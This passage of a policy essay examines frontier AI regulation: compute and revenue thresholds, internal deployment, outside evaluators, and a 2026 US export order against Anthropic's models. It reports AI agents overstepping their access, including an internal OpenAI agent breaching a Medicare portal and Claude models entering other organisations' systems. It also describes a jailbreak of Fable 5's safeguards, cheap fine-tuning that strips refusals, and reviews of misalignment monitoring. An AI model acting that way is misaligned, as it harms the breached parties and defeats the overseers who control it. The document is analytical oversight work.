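| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million in computing costs | Vetoed in 2024 |
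| California SB 53, main duties | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, main duties | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Proposal by Ball and Ramakrishnan | More than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Not enacted |

Company triggers work well for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are large by any of these measures, but less well for the kinds of developer that often publish weights. A laboratory that spends $300 million a year, publishes a strong model and earns almost nothing from it would be exempt under the $1 billion spending test and from the main duties in both states, even if its model could do everything a regulated company's model could do a few months earlier. SB 53 does count the revenue of affiliated companies, so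 a laboratory whose parent company has high enough revenue would not be exempt. Lowering the spending threshold to $200 million would cover this laboratory too, but it would also burden many companies that pose little risk, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

A rule based on company size can be written to cover foreign laboratories, but it is harder to enforce because a regulator may be unable to inspect their accounts. The EU relies less on accounts and places duties on anyone who offers a model on the European market, wherever they are based. A developer that uploads its weights to a site such as Hugging Face remains responsible for the model. A foreign developer can avoid these duties by clearly excluding Europe from distribution. A company that builds the model into a product for Europeans then takes on the duties, although it probably knows much less about how the model was trained.

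A spin-off may be a way to evade a rule or a truly independent company. If a large developer splits its research among several subsidiaries to keep each below the limit, courts can treat them as one company, as they already do under banking and labour law. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such evasion to be obvious because there are so few frontier companies. But if ten researchers leave to found an independent company, they take their knowledge with them and can start from a published model instead of paying to train one. No rule about common ownership would cover them, and there seems to be little reason for it to do so until they build something dangerous.

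Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to this. They suggest using advanced models to strengthen defences, and mention strict controls on possessing powerful models as a conceivable last resort that would seriously restrict liberty. Their comparison with drugs also counts against their approach when weights are published. They argue that regulators can concentrate on the drug itself because its maker seldom does anything after shipping it that makes it riskier. The same is true of published weights. Other people may make the copies more dangerous, but supervising the developer's later conduct will do little about that.

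### The use

Use-based rules apply when someone uses AI for a particular purpose, regardless of which model it is or who made it. Most of the EU's AI Act works this way, including its rules for high-risk uses. These rules don't depend on how developers train models, so a new training method doesn't make them obsolete. They also suit open-weight models in one respect, because regulators can find a bank that uses AI to judge loan applications just as easily whether it rents a closed model or runs its own copy of an open one.

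Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing software Drupal, argues more broadly on dri.es that responsibility should follow control. A model can write a command that deletes a database, but whether the command runs depends on the permissions a product's builders gave the model. Buytaert once wanted software regulated the way the US approves drugs, but gave up the idea because a general-purpose model has far more intended uses than a drug. He now compares AI with cars. Manufacturers must meet safety standards, drivers need a licence, and in many states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

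This is a sensible division of responsibility for ordinary products, but it can be expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments for AI used in decisions that could materially affect someone's access to work, credit or health care, and it defined those decisions very broadly. A business that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm determines who sees the ad.

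The European rules have also had problems, and in June 2026 the European Parliament approved postponing the high-risk ones. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that legislators delayed the rules without reducing their requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Act will take full effect only in 2028. Use-based rules avoid having to define a frontier model, but legislators have to foresee the important uses of a general-purpose technology and write workable standards for each.

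A more serious objection to regulating use is that some harms can't be repaired afterward. Penalties work on businesses with something to lose, but they are unlikely to deter someone who wants to cause an epidemic. The developer of a closed model can still refuse that person's requests, but with an open-weight model, the person the rule is meant to stop controls the use. Some faults also originate in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that if a model has learned to deceive people, its users generally can't detect this and may be its victims.

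Buytaert accepts much of this and agrees that publishing the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control over it. A government could then block the release if it had clear evidence that the release would make mass-casualty or similarly large-scale harm much easier than closed models and other tools already do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger rather than just send people to another country's model. In July 2026 Buytaert knew of no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached this level, but expected that one eventually would.

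A government could hardly ever meet the second condition if a foreign developer is about to publish a similar model, although delaying release by a few months might give hospitals or software companies time to prepare. Both conditions also require someone to test the model before anyone uses it. Use-based regulation can therefore handle most uses of AI without measuring capability, but not the worst ones.

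### Who answers for a modified model

Each of these triggers becomes harder to apply when people modify a model that someone else trained. The AI Act puts its duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name. The European Commission treats someone who modifies another developer's model as the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

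For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train it on another 5.2 trillion tokens. If someone removed its trained-in refusals by fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens, the same formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 10 million, or about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP. That is roughly 1/500,000 of the compute that would make the person a provider under the one-third test.

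If modifiers can't find out or estimate the original compute, they use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. Anyone who passes the test by modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the duties for such models. The Commission admits that few modifications currently pass the test and says it set the rule mainly with the future in mind.

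The line is set high to let the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive burdens, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Without such a line, thousands of hobbyists and small firms would have to write documentation for minor changes. But the test measures effort, and removing safeguards takes very little. Since the one-third figure is only an indication, the Commission could still decide that a modification that took little effort had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. It would first have to find the modification and the person who made it. Whether that person should pay for any resulting harm is a separate question of liability.

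With closed models this gap is smaller, because customers usually fine-tune them on the developer's servers. The European Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification, so the original developer may remain responsible. The developer can also inspect the customer's training data and refuse to run the fine-tuning.

### Changing a threshold without a new law

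European officials can correct a bad threshold in several ways without a new statute. The quickest is to change the guidelines, which are the Commission's non-binding interpretation of the Act. The guidelines contain the one-third test, the list of what counts as training compute, and the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which a model that generates language, images or video probably counts as general-purpose. The Commission consulted on a different figure for that lower threshold in April and May 2025 and published the current one in July.

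The 10^25 threshold is part of the Act, but the Commission can change it, or add benchmarks and other indicators, by delegated rule-making. It can also designate a single model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The extra duties begin as soon as the developer learns of the decision, and it must wait six months before asking for a reassessment. In California, by contrast, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

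A regulator with the power to revise a training-compute threshold still has to decide whether to raise or lower it. The growing number of large models is a reason to raise it, since otherwise regulators will spend their time on models that are far from the frontier. The success of small reasoning models is a reason to lower it. If the Commission raised the EU threshold to 10^26, it would exclude Llama 3.1 405B, along with many smaller and newer models that are better at mathematics and programming. Lowering it to 10^24 would cover more of those models but also a great many harmless ones, so no single figure for training compute solves both problems.

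Designation handles this better because officials can pick out a small but capable model without changing the general threshold. Any fixed compute threshold soon covers the wrong models, but a law can still combine a rough threshold with a power to make exceptions. How well this works depends on whether officials notice the exceptions in time. A developer whose model falls below the threshold doesn't have to notify the Commission before release, so officials may first learn what the model can do when the public does. If the model is open-weight, people will have downloaded copies before the developer's extra duties begin.

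## What regulators cannot see inside companies with closed models

Once a closed model is on sale, its developer is no longer the only source of information about it. Customers complain in public, researchers pay for access and run tests, and journalists and competitors look for faults. None of this happens with a model that only the developer's staff use, although it may be more capable than anything on the market.

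A frontier developer knows much more about its models than the regulator does, an imbalance economists call information asymmetry. The developer knows which models it has, what they can do and what its staff use them for, and it holds the records of what went wrong. The regulator knows only what the developer has disclosed and what outsiders can learn from the products. The difference is greatest for internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it.

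A company can overlook incidents recorded in its own transcripts, and outsiders cannot search for them without access to those transcripts. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search was incomplete. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

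### Models that stay inside the company

In mid-July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was unreleased. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it Model 2 and rates it slightly above Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. The press reported the disclosure a month later, in articles such as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that a model can be riskier inside the company than as a product. Companies often let staff use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. They may also let an internal model read private code, run programs on company servers and start training runs, which a customer's chatbot cannot do. Some of this work goes into building the company's next models, so decisions that outsiders cannot examine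 shape what it later sells.

Companies have a strong commercial incentive to keep their best models to themselves. AI researchers are scarce, and Stix and colleagues expect a company that automates part of AI research to pull further ahead of its rivals. It might then sell less of its best technology to keep that advantage. This was largely a forecast when their paper came out in April 2025. Model 2 is consistent with the forecast, but a company may also hold a model back for a few months to finish testing it.

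Outside testers have usually seen a model only in its final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. It cites an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, and says no test of a final version could have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

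### Why laws about products miss internal use

Most product law takes effect when a company puts something on the market, so it can miss AI models that a company keeps in-house. The clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in September 2025. It would require developers to give the government code, training data and weights on request, and would forbid them to deploy a model if they refused. But it defines deployment as giving access to someone "outside the custody of the developer", so, as Kwon and Casper point out, the ban would not affect a company that never releases the model. Officials would also have to know that the model existed before they could ask about it.

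The EU's AI Act probably covers most internal use. It applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", and its exception for scientific research seems too narrow to include work on commercial models. The duties for general-purpose models apply only once a model is placed on the market, but a recital (an explanatory passage in the statute) counts a model as placed there once its developer builds it into a system that goes into service. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal models, since staff normally use them with tools and connections to other software.

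Even so, European regulators get less information about these models. The code of practice requires a detailed report, with test results, when a company places a model on the market. When a company uses a model only internally, according to Kwon and Casper, officials mainly receive the company's safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures. This is hard to reconcile with the recital, because if building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the detailed report should arguably be due then too, though this argument remains untested.

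Stix and colleagues were more hopeful about existing language. They examined over 20 enacted and proposed laws in the United States and the EU and found that a regulator could interpret "deploy" to include internal use in most of them. This would help a regulator prepared to defend that interpretation in court. California and New York have since ruled it out in their own laws by defining deployment as making a model available to a third party, though both address internal use in separate clauses.

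Regulators also have difficulty deciding when to inspect an internal model. A developer has to keep each version of a model it sells fairly stable, because customers build software around it, but it doesn't have to do this for models used only by its own staff. Engineers can train an internal model further every few days, connect it to new tools, or split it into several variants. The company can come to rely on an experimental model without anyone deciding to deploy it.

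Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it on more internal code and adds tools throughout February. By March the model may be much more capable, even though no single change was large. Under the European code, a developer has to reassess a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe a change has "materially undermined" its earlier safety case. Under the California and New York laws, the developer writes its own criteria for when a modified model needs new disclosures. Both rules keep up with changes to a model better than an annual inspection would, but they leave the company to judge when a change is significant enough to act on.

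### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the most direct attempts to get this information from companies. The table follows Kwon and Casper's analysis of the two laws as of January 2026. Most of the duties apply only to developers that meet both a compute test and a revenue test.

| Duty | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Reach into internal use |
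| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework and review it every year | Yes | Yes | Must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Publish a report on a new model | Before release | Before release | None |
| Send the state a confidential summary of risk assessments | Every quarter | Every quarter | Specifically about internal use |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Must state whether internal use was involved |
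| Report an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | The same |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes, for staff who work on safety risks | No | Staff can report what they see inside |
| Register with the state | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Identifies the company but not its models |

Both states also require companies to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. It could refer to how many employees use the model, how many hours they use it or how much the company depends on the results. A developer could delay the review for a long time by calling its use experimental.

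The quarterly summaries go further than anything the EU requires for internal models, but the laws do not entitle the state to the underlying test results or to any independent way of checking the summaries. A company could mislead officials by leaving out an inconvenient test, without stating anything false. Officials would then depend on an employee to notice the omission, understand that it mattered and risk a career to report it. New York's RAISE Act sets the faster deadline for reporting incidents but gives that employee no protection.

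Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026 and effective from the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits address the lack of verification in the other two laws. How much they reveal about internal models will depend on whether auditors can open test records and usage logs or only check that the company followed its own procedures. If METR's faster trend continues, the best models could have a time horizon more than ten times as long when the first audits begin.

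### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Someone had asked it to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then turned to Medicare's statistics portal. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

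| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, after reviewing billions of past agent runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | Staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
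| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach by this date | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach later that month. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that Albanese had complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, and Albanese said the government did not believe the agent had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

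For most of the first 54 days, the developer may not have known about the breach. It then knew for 29 days without telling the victim. The last nine days were the Australian government's own delay, which better procedures could have shortened. A reporting deadline can shorten only the middle period, and in this case it might not have done so. SB 53 was in force, but it requires reports to California, not to a foreign agency that has been attacked. Its definition of a critical safety incident also centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a breach of a statistics portal might not have qualified. The RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline would have had the same problem if the law had been in effect.

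Australia learned of the attack on its computers from the company whose model had carried it out. This supports the premise that regulators depend on developers for information, but internal models sometimes leave traces outside the company. With better monitoring, Services Australia might have noticed the intrusion itself, even if it could not have told whose agent was responsible.

### What outside evaluators found

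Developers have begun letting outside evaluators see internal material. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally, which METR published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR has since reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, and these reviews are the best available evidence of how public and private accounts differ.

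In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May, when the model was already on sale, and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff, and its summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because its own tests supported it and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a major field of research. Reviewers of an unreleased model cannot draw on public experience.

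In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August report's claim that misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The three METR researchers read the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that METR's own methods would have detected a higher risk.

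The public version of Anthropic's report left out examples that had led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The omission made the company look safer, though Anthropic may have had good security reasons for it, since detailed examples of weak monitoring could help an attacker. Someone reading only the public report could not have known whether the missing examples counted for or against the company. The finding of low risk will also go out of date quickly, because it depends on the models' capabilities being limited, and those capabilities are growing fast.

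In August Anthropic's public report said that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, but less than twofold. In the private version, the company's best estimate was slightly under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate but left out most of the uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

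METR also published its own findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could state its broad conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say which conclusions depended on them. The public therefore has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a favourable answer, but nobody else can check the reasoning.

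### The terms of access

Anthropic changed the terms it gives evaluators during this period. It could have vetoed or redacted the October review but did neither. On October 15 it announced that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. A team of six works in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*).

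OpenAI followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with a limited assignment:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.
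- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say how redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In the commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes these terms and welcomes the programme, but finds it well short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September.

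Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

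The restriction on employees matters because, although evaluators can see from the logs what a model did, employees can tell them which logs to look at. An employee who has to be approved by management may leave out embarrassing details. More access would still not be enough if the evaluators lacked the skill to use it or nobody could repeat their tests, a point EconoTimes attributes to Irene Solaiman, now policy chief at Hugging Face. Both programmes are also voluntary, so a company could narrow the terms after an unwelcome report.

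### The companies' case for secrecy

Companies have real reasons not to publish everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Training methods can be expensive to develop, and a competitor could copy them from a detailed description. Kwon and Casper accept that confidential reports to a government might leak or become public through freedom-of-information laws. A powerful internal model is also a valuable target for spies, and a file describing its capabilities and security would help them decide where to attack.

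Reporting also takes time, especially when regulators want more detail. If Anthropic had to explain each of the 9.2 million transcripts that its first automated scan flagged for closer review, its safety staff would do little else, and regulators could not read all the explanations. A vague definition of internal deployment could also extend reporting requirements to harmless experiments. These burdens are a much weaker objection to a quarterly summary than to a demand for every record, especially for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

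The cryptographic findings of autumn 2026 are the hardest case for full disclosure. Work with unreleased models revealed weaknesses in encryption, and governments learned of them from the companies. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. Immediately publishing all the details would have shown criminals which systems to attack before anyone could replace those systems.

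In this case secrecy was reasonable, and the companies volunteered the information to people who could act on it. Government cryptographers can check a mathematical attack without seeing the model that found it, but they cannot check whether the companies have told them everything, or whether another developer has found the same weakness and kept quiet. The laws on frontier models fit this situation poorly because they cover a model's risks and accidents, and a newly discovered attack is neither, at least until someone uses it. Governments therefore depend on the company that finds the next attack to tell them in time.

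### Disclosing internal models

Stix and colleagues recommend that developers give selected government agencies a document on an internal model's capabilities, test results and safeguards before using the model. They also recommend that companies test for covert misbehaviour before internal use, limit which employees and AI systems can use the model, set up two internal bodies to supervise it, and plan with governments for emergencies. They address these recommendations to companies rather than legislators, and suggest that governments could offer access to energy and better security in return.

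Kwon and Casper outline possible legal rules without endorsing a particular set. Duties could begin when a company relies on a model for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards, whatever the company calls the project. They could instead begin when the total computing a model does in use passes a set limit, which officials could verify more easily but which would track danger less closely. Because models are updated constantly, a law could require companies to record each modification and let inspectors read the records. Penalties could include fines scaled to revenue, a ban on selling models until internal use complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what their models can do.

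Regulators in other industries can look inside a company without publishing its secrets. US nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants, with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies submit their trial plans before testing begins. Inspecting AI companies would be harder. A reactor changes slowly, and its inspectors know what a normal reading looks like, but AI regulators would need staff who can interpret unfamiliar tests on a model that may be different next month. The companies being inspected also want to hire those people.

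For now, regulators do depend on information held by developers, but much of that dependence comes from law rather than technology. A closed model's records are held by one company, and a government can order that company to open them. Requiring developers to notify regulators confidentially when they start relying on a model stronger than any they sell would be an inexpensive first step, since so few companies would have to file. Officials would then know which model to ask about, but they would still depend on the developer's own tests to determine that it was stronger.

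## The June 2026 order that took a closed model offline

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could withdraw both models because they were closed, and within hours it had withdrawn them from every customer worldwide. The United States had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

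### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, had extra safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic made it available only to a small group of trusted organisations for finding and fixing software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

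Amazon's chief executive told the government about the finding, and on June 12 officials telephoned Anthropic. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with the company who said it had 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that the letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. Its older models stayed available.

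| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a licence for foreigners' access, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| June 14 | More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts ask the government to lift the restrictions |
| June 18 | Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House send Lutnick twelve questions |
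| June 23 | A customer of Anthropic sues the government |
| June 26 | Commerce exempts a list of trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the requirement for both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The partial exemption brought back Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, before Fable 5. Officials knew exactly which organisations would be using Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick's second letter, which also exempted the foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic.

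### The legal basis

The United States requires a licence to export certain goods, software and technical information with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs this system under the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually controls an item by publishing a rule, but it can also tell one company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that certain transactions now need a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. BIS has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains.

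Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited:

- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

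Neither provision easily fits an order this broad. The military intelligence provision concerns a short list of countries, but the order applied to Canadians as well as Russians. Commerce could answer that a Russian agency might get access through a Canadian account. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give that fear some basis, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds. The emerging technology provision comes with a process of interagency review and public notice. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, the House members asked whether Lutnick had followed that process.

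The order reached people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which covers any "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. If a company in California shows controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in its office, the regulations treat this as an export to Canada. Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights probably receive a release of technology, but ordinary users receive only answers from Anthropic's servers.

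BIS had held for years that using software in this way was not an export. BIS (2009), an advisory opinion on cloud computing, concluded that a company renting out computing capacity was not the exporter of data that its customers produced and sent abroad. An opinion from 2011 added that cloud companies did not need deemed-export licences for foreign technical staff who could see customers' controlled data. The closest precedent is BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which found that software was not exported when customers used it on a provider's servers without downloading it. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), that opinion allowed the online software industry to grow without treating each customer's session as a possible export.

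Congress also seemed to think that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The bill is only suggestive evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about powers an agency already has. The three opinions were also answers to specific questions, none of which concerned AI.

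Commerce had two possible arguments. One is that access to a model amounts to release because it lets a foreign laboratory copy the model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can, with much effort, reconstruct source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make model access a release if the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code one.

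The other argument is that the models' answers may themselves count as controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which could cover instructions for a cyberattack. This argument is easier to reconcile with the old opinions, because the 2009 opinion concerned data that customers produced on rented computers, while an AI developer supplies the system that writes the answer. But it supports controlling dangerous answers, and Lutnick had restricted the models as a whole. To justify that, Commerce would have had to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the models from giving dangerous answers.

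No court ruled on whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike it down, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's authority. Legion sued on the eleventh day of the 18-day order and dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce could therefore issue a similar letter with no ruling for or against it, and if it again lifted the order within a few weeks, a court might again have no time to rule.

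### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the bypass from the first day. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. When it later tested other models on the same tasks, many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit a single flaw.

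Administration officials described something much worse in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a bypass that opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything and said the first call contained no details, only the demand to withdraw Fable 5. The two sides also disagree about what the government knew before the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 by then.

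Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in finding the bypass harmless, but its comparison is still useful evidence because the other models were public and the government could run the same tests on them. The cybersecurity experts who signed the June 14 open letter also supported Anthropic's position. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* later counted more than 120 signatures. Although weaker models could match what the Amazon researchers had obtained, someone else using the same technique might have obtained more. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, and that government testers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong both before and after the fix.

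### A scale for severity

The two sides were partly talking about different things. Anthropic called the bypass "narrow", which describes how many kinds of request it works on. Sacks's term "cyber weapon" describes how much damage the results could do. A narrow bypass can be much more dangerous than a broad one, depending on what each unlocks and whether a search engine would give the same answers. Developers and governments had no agreed scale that measured breadth and potential damage separately, so officials had no published standard for when to act and Anthropic had none to appeal to.

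Anthropic then proposed four criteria for rating a bypass of a model's safeguards, or "jailbreak":

- Capability gain is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools that already exist, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks on which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
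- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

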